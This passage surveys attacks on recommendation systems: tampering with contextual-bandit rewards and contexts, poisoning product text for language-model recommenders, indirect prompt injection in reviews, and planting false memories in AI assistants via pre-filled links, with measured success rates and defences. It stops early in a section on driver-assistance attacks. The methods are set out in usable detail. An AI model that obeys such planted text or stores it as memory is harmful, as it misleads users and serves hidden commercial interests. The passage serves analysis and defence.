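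For a visitor who cares mostly about politics, with context (0.9, 0.1), A scores 0.56 and B scores 0.33. The gap is 0.23, so the attacker needs a shift of just over 0.46, more than eleven times as long.

The attacker can therefore most easily change the article shown to visitors for whom the wrong article loses the fewest clicks. Showing B to the first visitor loses two clicks per hundred such visits, and showing it to the second loses 23. If the attacker can't shift any context by more than 0.1, the attack can only reverse gaps of up to 0.05, so wrong choices lose at most five clicks per hundred visits.

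This limit matters more to some attackers than to others. The publisher of article B gains one display from every reversed choice, whatever the gap, so it can target the visitors with the smallest gaps. A rival who wants to ruin the site's recommendations would do best to target the visitors with the largest gap that the attack can still overcome.

The calculation covers only a false context's effect on the current choice. A learning system also adds the false context to its data, and some attacks do most of their damage through that data.

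### Changing yesterday's clicks

A busy site may update its estimates only every few hours or overnight. Ma and colleagues consider an attacker who breaks into the site's records before the update and changes the rewards. The attacker picks a target context $x^*$ and a target article $a^*$, and looks for the smallest changes that will make the site show that article to that kind of visitor. If $\Delta_a$ is the list of changes to the recorded rewards for article $a$, the problem in slightly simplified notation is

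$$\min \sum_a \lVert \Delta_a \rVert^2 \quad \text{so that} \quad \text{score}_{a^*}(x^*) \ge \text{score}_a(x^*) + m \;\text{ for every other article } a .$$

The margin $m$ is a small lead that the attacker chooses. The estimated weights are a linear function of the rewards, and the uncertainty bonus doesn't depend on the rewards. The problem is therefore a convex quadratic programme with linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly.

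In the solution, the change to record $i$ for the target article is proportional to $x_i^{\top} V_{a^*}^{-1} x^*$, so the attack mostly alters the records of visitors who resemble the target visitor. If all visitors are alike, it spreads the change evenly. For example, suppose article A has 30 clicks from 99 visitors and article B has 20 from 99, giving estimates of 0.30 and 0.20. To give B a lead of 0.01, the attack lowers each of A's rewards by 0.056 and raises each of B's by the same amount.

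Ma and colleagues assume that a reward can take any value, but every reward in a click log is 0 or 1, so even these small changes would look obviously wrong there. The attacker would have to change whole records instead, for example by deleting six of A's clicks and inventing five for B.

The attacker also needs full knowledge of the algorithm and access to all the historical data. Even then, the attack can't work for some contexts. Suppose that the context contains only the visitor's region, with a separate entry for each region, and that neither the target article nor some other article has ever been shown to anyone from the target visitor's region. Both articles then have an estimate of zero for this visitor, whatever the recorded rewards are, and only their uncertainty bonuses can differ. Unless the target's bonus exceeds the other article's by at least $m$, no change to the rewards can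 give it the required lead. Ma and colleagues prove that the attack is impossible only in cases of this kind. An attacker who could also add visits or change contexts would not face the same limit.

The attack usually affects other visitors too. In the two-number example, the site shows A whenever a visitor's interest in politics is more than 1.33 times their interest in sport. To reach the visitor at (0.6, 0.4), whose ratio is 1.5, the attacker moves the dividing line to just above 1.5, so everyone between 1.33 and 1.5 also gets B. Ma and colleagues show that the affected contexts always form rays, meaning that if one visitor's article changes, it also changes for every visitor with the same proportions of interests. They suggest that these side effects could help a defender notice the attack, but they have no formula for how many visitors it affects.

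### Changing clicks as they arrive

*Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* considers an attacker who sits between the visitors and the site throughout the algorithm's learning. In the first version, the attacker sees each context and each choice, and can change the reward before the algorithm receives it. The attacker replaces the reward with random noise that averages zero unless the site shows a target article, in which case the reward is left unchanged.

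This works against any algorithm that learns well. The false rewards describe a consistent world in which nobody is interested in the other articles, and a good algorithm will adapt to that world. Most bandit algorithms come with a guarantee that their regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$. Here that guarantee helps the attacker, because it limits how often the algorithm will show something else:

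$$\text{rounds without a target article} \;\le\; \frac{\text{regret in the false world}}{\text{lowest click rate of the target}} .$$

For example, if an algorithm has a regret of 1,000 over a million visits, and at least 5% of every kind of visitor would click on the target article, it shows other articles at most 20,000 times, so the attacker has to interfere in at most 2% of the visits. In general, the site shows a target article in all but $o(T)$ of $T$ rounds, so the share of rounds that show other articles shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

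The proof needs bounded rewards and a target with some appeal to every kind of visitor. The paper's abstract describes the attacker's total change to the rewards as growing like $\log T$, but that result applies to a version of the attack designed for LinUCB. For an arbitrary algorithm, the proof shows only that the total grows more slowly than $T$. The total leaves out what it would take to get between the visitors and the site.

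The researchers tested a gentler version of the attack, which lowers each reward only as far as needed. They ran it for a million rounds on synthetic data and on two public data sets, MovieLens film ratings and Jester joke ratings. Without an attack, LinUCB chose the target in 2.4% of rounds on Jester and 2.5% on MovieLens. With the attack, it chose the target in 92% of rounds on Jester and 94% on MovieLens.

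They also attacked Exp4, an algorithm meant for environments where rewards may change in any way, and it chose the target in 94% to 99% of rounds. Exp4 can cope with changing rewards, but it still relies on the rewards it receives and cannot detect that the visitors' real reactions were different.

### Changing every visitor's context

In the second version, the attacker can change only the contexts. The paper's attack leaves LinUCB's current choice unchanged but corrupts what LinUCB learns from it. This differs from the two-article example, where the context is shifted just far enough to reverse the choice.

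When LinUCB is about to show a non-target article, the attacker multiplies every number in the context by the same large factor. Both terms of the score grow by that factor for every article, so the ranking stays the same. With a factor of 10, the visitor at (0.6, 0.4) becomes (6, 4), A scores 4.4 and B scores 4.2, and the site still shows A. But the visitor still has a 44% chance of clicking, so LinUCB learns from data in which someone with ten times the usual interest in politics and sport is no more likely to click than an ordinary reader.

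If the attacker does this every time the site is about to show A, LinUCB eventually learns weights of about (0.06, 0.02) for A instead of (0.6, 0.2). For the genuine context (0.6, 0.4), A then scores 0.044 and B scores 0.42, so the site shows B and the attacker no longer needs to interfere.

The attacker sets the factor to $2/\nu$, where $\nu$ is a click rate that the target is sure to reach with any visitor. No article has a click rate above 1, so after the attack a non-target article seems to have a rate of at most $\nu/2$, which is less than the target's.

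Each change the attacker makes to a context is much larger than the shift needed to reverse a single choice. Multiplying (0.6, 0.4) by 10 moves it a distance of about 6.5, while a shift of 0.04 is enough to reverse the choice once. The total change stays small in the long run only because the attacker can stop once LinUCB has learned the wrong weights. The proven bound on this total grows like the cube of $\log T$ and contains large constants. With ten articles, the corresponding bound on the number of non-target rounds is $3{,}200\,z^3$, where $z$ grows with $\log T$ and depends on the noise and the length of the context vectors. Once $z$ passes about 6.8, the bound exceeds a million, so it gives no guarantee for a million visits.

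The conditions are also much stricter than for false rewards. The attacker has to know LinUCB's internal state to predict each choice, be able to interfere at any time, and know a valid $\nu$. The paper argues that an advertiser could estimate $\nu$ from earlier campaigns for the same product. LinUCB also assumes that no context is longer than some limit $L$. The enlarged contexts must stay within it, so the genuine ones can't be longer than $\nu L/2$, which is a tenth of the limit if $\nu$ is 0.2. A site could defeat this particular attack by scaling every context to the same length before using it.

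In the experiments, the contexts didn't always meet the length condition, and the attacker cut the enlarged ones back to the limit. The researchers made 30% of the options targets, so an algorithm that chose at random would pick a target about 30% of the time. The table shows how often three algorithms picked a target with and without the attack.

| Algorithm | Synthetic data | Jester | MovieLens |
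|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 29% → 99% | 27% → 98% | 31% → 99.6% |
| ε-greedy | 26% → 90% | 26% → 99.9% | 32% → 99.9% |
| Linear Thompson Sampling | 27% → 31% | 26% → 97% | 33% → 99% |

The ε-greedy algorithm usually shows the option with the best estimate and sometimes a random one. Linear Thompson Sampling draws random weights that are consistent with its data and shows the option that scores best under those weights. The proof covers neither algorithm, because the attacker can't be sure which option either will show. Randomness protected Thompson Sampling on the synthetic data but not on the two real data sets, so it isn't a dependable defence.

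### Changing one visitor's context

In the third version, the attacker controls a single visitor's device, for example through malware, and can change only that visitor's context. The attacker still needs to know all of the algorithm's parameters. On each visit, the attacker computes the smallest change to the context that would make the algorithm show the target.

Such a shift doesn't always exist. Suppose a third article, C, has weights (0.45, 0.4), exactly halfway between A's and B's. C's score is always the average of the other two, so it can never be the highest, and no false context will make the site show it. At (0.6, 0.4), for example, C scores 0.43. While the site's estimates are still uncertain, each article has a region of plausible weights. The attack on LinUCB is possible if some point in a target's region lies outside the smallest convex shape that contains the regions of all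 the non-target articles. A little-known article has a large region, so an attacker may be able to promote it even if its estimated weights are mediocre.

The total amount of tampering grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $\log T$. False contexts from one visitor don't make the algorithm favor the target in general, so the attacker has to keep changing the context on later visits.

To test this version, the researchers chose one visitor out of 100 and promoted the option that suited this visitor least. Without an attack, LinUCB chose that option in less than 0.5% of the visitor's rounds. With the best shifts, it chose that option in 88% of the visitor's rounds on synthetic data and in over 99.9% on Jester and MovieLens. Finding the best shift is slow, so they also tried a faster approximation, which reached 98% on Jester but only 4% on MovieLens.

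### An attacker that learns as well

These attacks on contexts assume that the attacker knows the algorithm's inner workings. AdvBandit, from a March 2026 preprint, replaces this knowledge with a surrogate model. It targets neural contextual bandits, which use a neural network instead of a weighted sum.

AdvBandit first watches which option the victim chooses in each context. It doesn't see the rewards. From the latest 400 rounds, it trains a model that gives each option a score $Q(x,a)$, made up of an estimated reward and an uncertainty bonus, and predicts the victim's choice with

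$$\hat\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{\exp(Q(x,a)/\tau)}{\sum_{b} \exp(Q(x,b)/\tau)} ,$$

where $\tau$ sets how strongly the prediction favours the highest score. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring from someone's choices what they are trying to achieve. AdvBandit retrains the model every 100 rounds because the victim keeps learning too.

AdvBandit then decides which rounds to attack. In the standard test, it can attack 200 of 5,000 rounds. It rates each context on the chance of success, the estimated loss to the victim, and how little suspicion the change would arouse. The overall score is the lowest of the three weighted ratings, so a high rating on one can't make up for a very low rating on another. AdvBandit attacks when the score is roughly in the top 4% of those it has seen. In one test, picking the rounds at random instead lowered the success rate from 42% to 25%. Timing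 also matters in attacks on physical systems such as driver assistance.

Finally, AdvBandit searches for a change to the context that makes the surrogate favour the option with the lowest estimated reward. No number in the context may change by more than 0.3. Penalties discourage changes that look statistically unusual or that differ sharply from the previous change. The attacker uses a second bandit to learn how much weight to give to success and to each penalty.

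On data from the review site Yelp, AdvBandit had these success rates against five algorithms:

| Victim | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | Neural network with an uncertainty bonus | 78.8% |
| Neural-LinUCB | The same, with a bonus based only on the network's last layer | 76.6% |
| NeuralTS | Neural version of Thompson Sampling | 66.0% |
| RobustBandit | Linear rule designed to withstand false data | 58.2% |
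| R-NeuralUCB | NeuralUCB with less weight on suspicious records | 53.4% |

In a comparison with earlier attacks on R-NeuralUCB, AdvBandit had an average target-pull ratio of 0.47 to 0.55 across three data sets, depending on the number of attacks. The best earlier attack had a ratio of 0.21 to 0.33. The ratio is presumably the share of attacked rounds in which the victim chose the target, since 60 attacks are unlikely to control half of 5,000 rounds. The comparison probably overstates AdvBandit's advantage, because the best earlier attack was designed to tamper with the algorithm's actions and another was designed to change logged rewards.

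The preprint's figures are also hard to reconcile. Its appendix gives success rates of 57.8% for NeuralUCB and 41% for RobustBandit, which differ from the figures above although both sets refer to the same chart. For R-NeuralUCB on Yelp, several other tests give 42% instead of 53.4%. The victim's regret after 200 attacks ranges from 393 to 684 in what seems to be the same setting.

When AdvBandit attacked all 5,000 rounds, it reportedly succeeded in 51% of them and caused a regret of 721, which looks impossible. In the Yelp test, the right choice earns 1 and every wrong choice earns 0, so about 2,550 wrong choices should have produced a regret of about 2,550. Unless "success" means something else in this test, at least one of the numbers must be wrong. It seems safest to conclude only that a surrogate, a model that imitates the victim, helps the attacker. With the same limit on the size of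 the changes, the regret was 134 for random changes and 312 when the surrogate was used to pick the best of 500 random changes.

Each context in the test consists of ten numbers that summarize a user's tastes and ten that summarize a restaurant, all computed from past ratings, so the test also has little to do with time, place or recent actions. The learner has to find, among ten restaurants, the one that the user rated below two stars.

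### A margin that seems to point the wrong way

The preprint also offers a mathematical guarantee, based on what it calls the attackability margin:

$$\text{margin} = \Delta - 2L\varepsilon .$$

$\Delta$ is the true difference in expected reward between the best option and the target. $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker can make to the context. $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the reward function, so the expected reward changes by at most $L$ times the change in the context. According to the preprint, a positive margin means that the attacker can close the gap.

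The definition of $L$ seems to imply the opposite. A change of size $\varepsilon$ can lower the best option's apparent reward by at most $L\varepsilon$ and raise the target's by at most $L\varepsilon$, so it can close a gap of at most $2L\varepsilon$. If $\Delta$ is larger than that, the margin is positive and the best option stays ahead.

The two-article example shows the problem. $L$ is 0.67, the length of the longer of the two lists of weights. If the attacker can shift a context by 0.1, then $2L\varepsilon$ is about 0.13. For the politics reader at (0.9, 0.1), the margin is 0.23 − 0.13 = 0.10, which should make this visitor attackable, but reversing the choice takes a shift of more than 0.46. For the visitor at (0.6, 0.4), the margin is −0.11, although a shift of just over 0.04 is enough. An attacker who skipped contexts with a negative margin, as the preprint suggests in its appendix,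 would skip exactly the visitors whose article is easiest to change.

The proof in the appendix doesn't resolve this. It requires the gap to exceed $2L\varepsilon$, but $2L\varepsilon$ is the most that the attack can achieve. When $\varepsilon = 0$, an attacker who can't change anything would therefore have the largest possible margin. If the surrogate were accurate and the victim had little uncertainty left, the proof would then imply that the victim chooses the worst option without any interference. The main theorem would also imply that the victim's losses grow in proportion to the number of attacks that change nothing, which contradicts the preprint's assumption that the victim learns well when nobody attacks it.

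A defender could still use the margin by reading it the opposite way from the preprint. A positive margin would show that no change of size $\varepsilon$ can reverse the choice, if the algorithm has learned the true rewards and its uncertainty bonus is negligible. An attack might work when the margin is negative, but isn't certain to. Real algorithms don't quite meet these conditions. A neural network's estimates can change much faster with the context than the true rewards do, and training on false contexts can make those estimates worse. AdvBandit may therefore succeed in some cases where the margin is positive. The experiments don't depend on the theorem, but the claim that the damage must grow with the number of attacks has no valid proof.

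### Who could get between the visitor and the learner

An attacker who uses AdvBandit doesn't need to know the victim's model, but must see every visitor's context and every choice the algorithm makes, and must be able to change the context before the algorithm uses it. In the Yelp test, the context consists of numbers that a platform would normally compute on its own servers, so an outsider would never handle them.

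An employee or an intruder could have this access. But someone who can rewrite a site's data in real time can probably also change its recommendations directly. An attacker might still choose to corrupt the data because it is harder to notice and the effect can last after they lose access. Ma and colleagues' attacker needs to get in only once, between the end of the day and the nightly update, although the false records would have to stay in the log to affect later updates.

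A business partner may be a more realistic threat than an intruder. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* mentions an unscrupulous advertising publisher who tries to earn more at the advertisers' expense. A website that sells advertising space often sends the advertising system information about the page and the visitor, and the clicks happen on its own pages. It could misreport both this information and the clicks without breaking into anything. But it would see only its own share of the traffic, so the results for an attacker who can interfere in every round would not carry over directly.

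Malware on a visitor's device gives the attacker control over one person's context, and perhaps that person's clicks. If the reward is a purchase, the attacker can't easily fake it from the device, because someone has to pay. This is one reason an attacker might prefer to change the context rather than the reward.

The easiest attack is to pose as visitors. In the earlier example, A had 30 clicks from 99 visitors and B had 20, so with the bonus of 0.10 they score 0.40 and 0.30. An attacker visits the site repeatedly from fake accounts, sees A each time, and never clicks. After 40 such visits, A's score falls to 0.299 and the site switches to B. The switch would not last, because B's score falls as soon as a few real visitors ignore it, so the attacker would have to keep sending fake visits. Few are needed when only 99 people have seen each article. If 100 times as many had seen them, with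 the same click rates, the switch would take nearly 5,000 fake visits.

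## Planting text in what AI assistants read and remember

An attacker can mislead a recommender built on a language model by writing a product description or a review, whereas misleading a bandit requires falsifying numbers, such as a context vector or a click.

Suppose someone asks an assistant for ramen near the station tonight. The software retrieves descriptions and reviews of matching restaurants from a catalogue or the web and copies them into the prompt with the request. It may also add the time, the place, and facts it stored during earlier conversations, such as the user's dislike of noisy rooms. A language model then generates a recommendation from all this text. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

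The search often relies on embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. The software picks the descriptions whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the request's vector. A restaurant owner can therefore target a context by writing about it, without using fake accounts. A description that mentions Friday nights and late trains should match Friday-night requests better than lunchtime ones.

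Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, explain that planted text is dangerous once it reaches the prompt because the model receives everything as one sequence, with no structural difference between instructions and data, and can't reliably tell which source a passage came from. A restaurant review can therefore mislead the model with false evidence, such as an invented award, or contain an instruction to rank the restaurant first. The second method is indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions from outside content as if its user had given them.

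### Changing titles and tags

In *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how much a seller could gain by changing a few words. They used Amazon data on sports goods, beauty products and toys, and chose a tenth of the products at random as targets. Their most effective program, TextFooler, replaced words in a product's title with similar ones, checked the recommender's score after each change, and kept the changes that helped. It changed three or four words per title.

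On the recommender RecFormer, this raised the average target's share of top-fifty lists from 0.28% to 1.55% for sports goods, from 0.46% to 2.84% for beauty products and from 0.44% to 2.23% for toys. The targets appeared five or six times as often as before, though still in few lists. Fake profiles had almost no effect, because RecFormer relies on titles. Adding words of praise to the titles didn't help either, and reduced exposure by about 15% in two of the three data sets. TextFooler needed about 80 to 100 queries per product and access to the model's numerical scores, which a shopping site would not normally display.

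*Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems* (2024) extended the idea to whole product descriptions, using a language model to rewrite them.

Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025), in *Poison-RAG*, attacked a film recommender that retrieves films by their text. They used MovieLens data with 365 users and 3,079 films. The attacker can change only the tags, which are short labels such as "zombie" or "survival", and tries to promote rarely chosen films and demote popular ones. Each possible tag $t$ for a film $i$ gets the score

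$$A'(t,i) = \log\frac{P(t \mid \text{other class})}{P(t \mid \text{own class})} \times s(t,i).$$

For an obscure film, the "other class" is the popular films. The logarithm is large if the tag is much more common among popular films than among obscure ones, and $s(t,i)$ measures how well the tag suits the film. For example, if a tag makes up 2% of the tags on popular films and 0.5% of those on obscure films, the logarithm is 1.39. If $s(t,i)$ is 0.6, the tag scores 0.83. A tag that is equally common in both classes scores zero, however well it suits the film.

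The local attack chooses each film's new tags from similar films, while the global attack uses one pool of tags for the whole catalogue. The hit ratio here counts only recommendations that match what the user really chose. With one changed tag per film, the local attack lowered the hit ratio for popular films from 32.3% to 30.2%. The global attack backfired and raised it to 40.1%. Neither attack helped rarely chosen films, whose hit ratio fell from 9.1% to 4.5% with local changes and to 3.0% with global ones.

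Nazary and colleagues conclude that popular films are easier to manipulate than rare ones. This is plausible, since a popular film can drop many places in the ranking while an obscure one has to overtake thousands of others to rise, but the conclusion rests on small numbers. The reported percentages fit 192 cases for popular films and 66 for rare ones, so the local attack probably reduced the hits from 62 to 58 for popular films and from 6 to 3 for rare ones.

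The paper also presents machine-written descriptions and tags as a partial defence, because many films had no tags. Its results don't support this for popular films. With the added text, one local tag change cut their hit ratio from 37.5% to 19.8%, a much larger drop than without that text. It is also unclear what a single seller could achieve, because the attack changes the tags of popular and obscure films together, and a seller normally controls only their own listings. On a site where users write the tags, an attacker might be able to change those on rivals' listings too.

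### Commands and sales talk

Later experiments planted whole sentences. Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, gave language models 40 documents about wireless earbuds and asked for a ranking. Four of the documents were about a little-known Edifier model, and Paeng altered one of them. One version contained only persuasion, such as an emotional story and a false claim to be number one. Another contained only a hidden instruction to the model. A third combined the two and tripled the document's length. The table shows how often the Edifier earbuds came first or second.

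| Model | No attack | Persuasion | Instruction | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% | 0% |

The instruction more than doubled the rate with GPT-4o-mini and also raised it with three newer GPT models. It backfired with the two larger Claude models, which ranked other brands higher but did not refuse to answer or report a problem. Paeng points out that a competitor could exploit this by planting an obvious instruction in a document about a rival's product.

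With Opus, the instruction did harm beyond the document that contained it. When Paeng replaced that document with one about another brand, the earbuds still made the top two in 28% of runs, compared with 8% when the document remained and contained the instruction. With Sonnet, the rate was 8% in both cases, so the instruction did no more harm than losing the document. Paeng attributes the effect to safety training. That may be right, but the experiment compares families of models that differ in many other ways, and Haiku showed no such drop.

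Persuasion without any instruction worked well on Sonnet and Haiku, but the increases for GPT-4o-mini and Opus are small enough to be chance. A defence that looks for commands would miss this kind of text. *AgentLAB* (2026) gives a similar example with a shopping agent, a program that searches and buys on a user's behalf. The agent had instructions to spend little, and without planted text it chose an item priced close to the lowest. After the attacker added claims about the durability of premium products to search results and product pages, the agent bought one for $49.99, about 3.6 times the lowest price.

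Attackers can also plant text in product reviews. *ObliInjection* (2025) inserted a passage among Amazon reviews and asked a model to summarize them. The summary contained the attacker's chosen verdict ("useless", "amazing" or "average") in 97.7% to 99.0% of cases. The attacker had optimized the passage to work wherever it appeared among the reviews, so an ordinary fake review would probably do much worse.

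The success rate also depends on what the attacker wants. *Who Pays the Price* (2026) counts an attack on a shopping agent as successful only if the agent buys the product that the planted review recommends. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), the malicious reviewer only wants to stop the purchase of a particular product, so any other choice counts as a success. A review that steered the agent away from that product, but towards one the review didn't recommend, would succeed only by the second measure.

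### Buttons that ask an assistant to remember

Planted text can outlast the conversation if the assistant stores it. In *DrunkAgent* (2025), an attacker manipulates item descriptions in ordinary product listings to disturb the memories of recommending agents. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot also store facts about their users between conversations, and companies have tried to insert mentions of themselves among those facts.

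In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security team reported attempts to plant text in AI assistants' memory through links. Some websites have a button labelled "Summarize with AI", which opens an assistant with a request already filled in. Over 60 days, the team reviewed such links in email traffic and found about 50 distinct texts that contained both a request for a summary and an instruction to store the company as a trusted source or favour it in later conversations. A few also included whole passages of advertising.

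The texts came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, law and food. All were real businesses, not criminal groups, and one was a security company. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including website plug-ins, whose makers advertise them as a way to become more visible in AI answers.

These figures are counts of attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the text, or whether any recommendations changed. It also doesn't say how many links it examined, so its figures can't be used to work out how common the practice is. Its story of a finance chief who spends millions on the advice of a manipulated assistant is hypothetical, and its screenshot of a stored memory comes from a demonstration with a fictional website. Press reports were less careful. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly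 injecting ads* described the buttons as permanently skewing recommendations, and Search Engine Journal's *The Grounding Wars Are Coming* opened by telling the finance chief's story as if it had happened.

Microsoft says the effect of the texts varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Microsoft mentions this alongside its protections for Copilot. It sells both Copilot and the security software it recommends for finding such links, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the threat as widespread and its own assistant as well protected.

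### Independent measurements

*AI Recommendation Poisoning*, from Reflectiz, another security company, reports similar buttons on live marketing pages but adds that most links of this type are harmless. It does not measure the buttons' effect.

In a larger study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched web pages for phrases typical of instructions to AI systems. They covered 1.2 billion addresses, mostly from a public web archive of October 2025. After checking the matches, they confirmed 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages. Within the archive, about eight pages in a million contained such instructions.

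Only about 1,500 of the instructions were meant to manipulate a reputation. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems and 3,000 to identify bots. Probably far fewer businesses than instructions were involved, since one site contributed 541 copies of a text that presented the site's pages as the only trustworthy source on their subject.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested the instructions on 13 models. Smaller models that received the page as plain text followed the most, up to 8%. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate dropped to between 0.2% and 1.1%. These rates are far below those for optimized attacks, probably because most people who plant instructions copy a crude template. A search for typical phrases also misses persuasion that contains no command. The study doesn't cover memory or links with pre-filled requests, so it can't confirm or refute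 Microsoft's count.

### From a document to a later answer

A planted memory has to pass three stages, as *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) explains. The assistant must store it, retrieve it in a later conversation, and use it in the answer. The overall chance of success is

$$P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

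In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each stage for six models. They hid text in documents such as news articles and legal filings to make the assistant store a false fact about its user, such as a preference for a certain brand. A language model had improved the text over many rounds of trial and error. When the assistants managed their own memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the false preference or belief in 64% of cases, and the other five models did so in 89% to 99.8%. Commercial manipulation was among the easiest goals to achieve.

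A cruder method, which put the false fact in an invented user review, succeeded in 62% to 79% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It succeeded in less than 5% of cases with the two GPT models and never with Claude. The results also depended on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools the way Claude or Gemini does.

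The later stages depended strongly on the topic. When the new conversation was on a related topic, the software retrieved the false memory in 90% to 95% of cases, and the assistant then acted on it in 42% to 85%. In unrelated conversations, the software retrieved the memory in 3% to 8% of cases, and the assistant used it in 0% to 6% of those. A planted memory therefore works much like a fake rating aimed at one context, with the topic as the context.

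For GPT-5.5, the figures for related topics are 99.8%, 92% and 54%, which multiply to about 50%. If 2% of a user's conversations are about restaurants, a false memory about a restaurant would affect about half of those, or 1% of all conversations. As with the attack on Friday evening lists, the effect would be hard to see in an overall average.

An attacker can also aim the memory more precisely. Pulipaka and colleagues reword it so that its embedding is as close as possible to those of expected requests:

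$$\max_{m'} \; \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \text{sim}\big(e(m'), e(q)\big).$$

Here $m'$ is a rewording that keeps the original meaning, $e$ turns text into a vector, and $Q$ is a set of requests the user might make. If $Q$ contained only questions about where to eat on a Friday evening, the assistant should retrieve the memory mainly for such questions. This is an extrapolation, because the paper tested topics and not times of day.

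Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack on the public versions of three assistants. It planted the memory in 24 of 25 attempts each on ChatGPT and Claude, and in 22 of 25 on Kimi. They chose these cases from attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so the result shows that the attack can work on real products but not how often it would. The live tests checked only whether the memory was stored, not how it affected later recommendations.

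### Why a stored memory lasts

A false click loses influence as the user does other things, which limits profile pollution. For example, one of the two versions of the film recommender in *Poison-RAG* weights each past choice by $e^{-0.012d}$, where $d$ is the choice's age. If $d$ counts days, a false choice loses half its weight in 58 days and almost 99% in a year.

A memory store has no such decay unless its designers add one. *MemoryDojo* (2026) writes the process as

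$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $M_t$ is the memory after conversation $t$, $\tau_t$ is everything that happened in that conversation, and $U$ is the procedure that updates the memory. At the start of a conversation, $\rho$ selects the stored entries $c_t$ that suit the request $x_t$. An entry from last year can come up as readily as one from yesterday. It can still disappear, because $U$ may merge or rewrite entries, but new conversations about other subjects don't automatically push it out.

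Some agents may strengthen a false entry. Dash and colleagues describe agents that turn a completed task into a reusable procedure and revise it after each use. If an attacker planted a step in the procedure, every run without an error counts as evidence that the step is sound.

### Safeguards and how well they work

Microsoft lists four protections in its own products: filtering known attack patterns, separating user instructions from outside content, letting users see and control stored memories, and monitoring for new attacks. It gives no test results for any of them. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes research on defences against memory poisoning as limited.

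Pulipaka and colleagues tested some ways of separating instructions from content. One puts markers around outside text and tells the assistant not to form memories from anything between them. Another adds a warning to the assistant's standing instructions, and a program improves the warning by repeated testing. The table shows how often the assistants stored the false preference or belief. In the tests shown in the last column, the attacker adapted the planted text to the warning.

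| Model | No defence | Markers | Improved warning | Warning, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 69.6% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 4.8% | 6.2% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 78.8% | 0.4% | 25.2% |

(For the last figure, the paper's text gives 21.8%.) A defence that works almost perfectly on one model can be nearly useless on another. A simple, unoptimized warning left the rate above 85% for four of the six models. With the improved warning, the assistants still saved facts when users directly asked them to.

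Marking outside documents would not stop the buttons Microsoft found, because the text in the link arrives as the user's own request. The assistant would have to treat a pre-filled request as outside content too, or at least wait for the user to read it and press "send".

Filters that search for particular words can miss planted text. Microsoft advises security teams to search links for words such as "remember" and "trusted source", which should find the crude texts in its report, but Dash and colleagues describe attacks that contain no such words. An attacker can state a false fact that looks worth saving, or repeat a claim across several documents so that the assistant treats it as important when it summarizes the conversation. In their tests on two agent systems, memory attacks succeeded in 50% of cases on average, and existing defences against prompt injection only partly covered them.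 A document scanner in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests located the planted text with a score above 0.96 out of 1, but those documents contained an instruction to store something.

For recommendations, a filter should also remove the suspicious text before the ranking model reads it. Paeng tried six defensive prompts on the Claude models, and none of them restored the earbuds' ranking. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that rewrites product titles before the recommender uses them, but it only partly protected against word substitution.

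Copilot users can view their stored memories and delete them one by one, which helps someone who already suspects a problem. But an entry that calls a company a good source on accounting software may look like something the user once said, and Microsoft warns that people may not realize someone has manipulated their assistant. The list would be more useful if each entry showed where it came from, but Dash and colleagues report that current systems have no robust way to track this. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) calls for similar checks on the origin of item descriptions.

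An assistant could also ask for confirmation before it saves anything. No published study seems to have measured how many false memories this would stop. A general question would probably work badly, because one of the attacks that Dash and colleagues describe waits for the user to give a routine "yes" and uses that as permission to store the planted text. A better confirmation would show the exact sentence to be saved and the page it came from. Someone who had clicked a button for a summary would then see that the page also contained text meant to be stored permanently in the assistant's memory.

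## Attacks timed to the state of a driver-assistance system

The same false command to a driver-assistance system can be harmless at one moment and cause a crash at another, so an attacker might use accurate context to choose when to act. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it to stay a safe distance behind the car ahead, and lane centring steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Drivers who use these functions still have to watch the road and be ready to take over.

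### When a false command becomes dangerous

Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s is catching up with one travelling at 25 m/s, and a false command makes it accelerate by 2 m/s² for 2.5 seconds. The gap shrinks by

$$5 \times 2.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 2.5^2 \approx 19 \text{ m},$$

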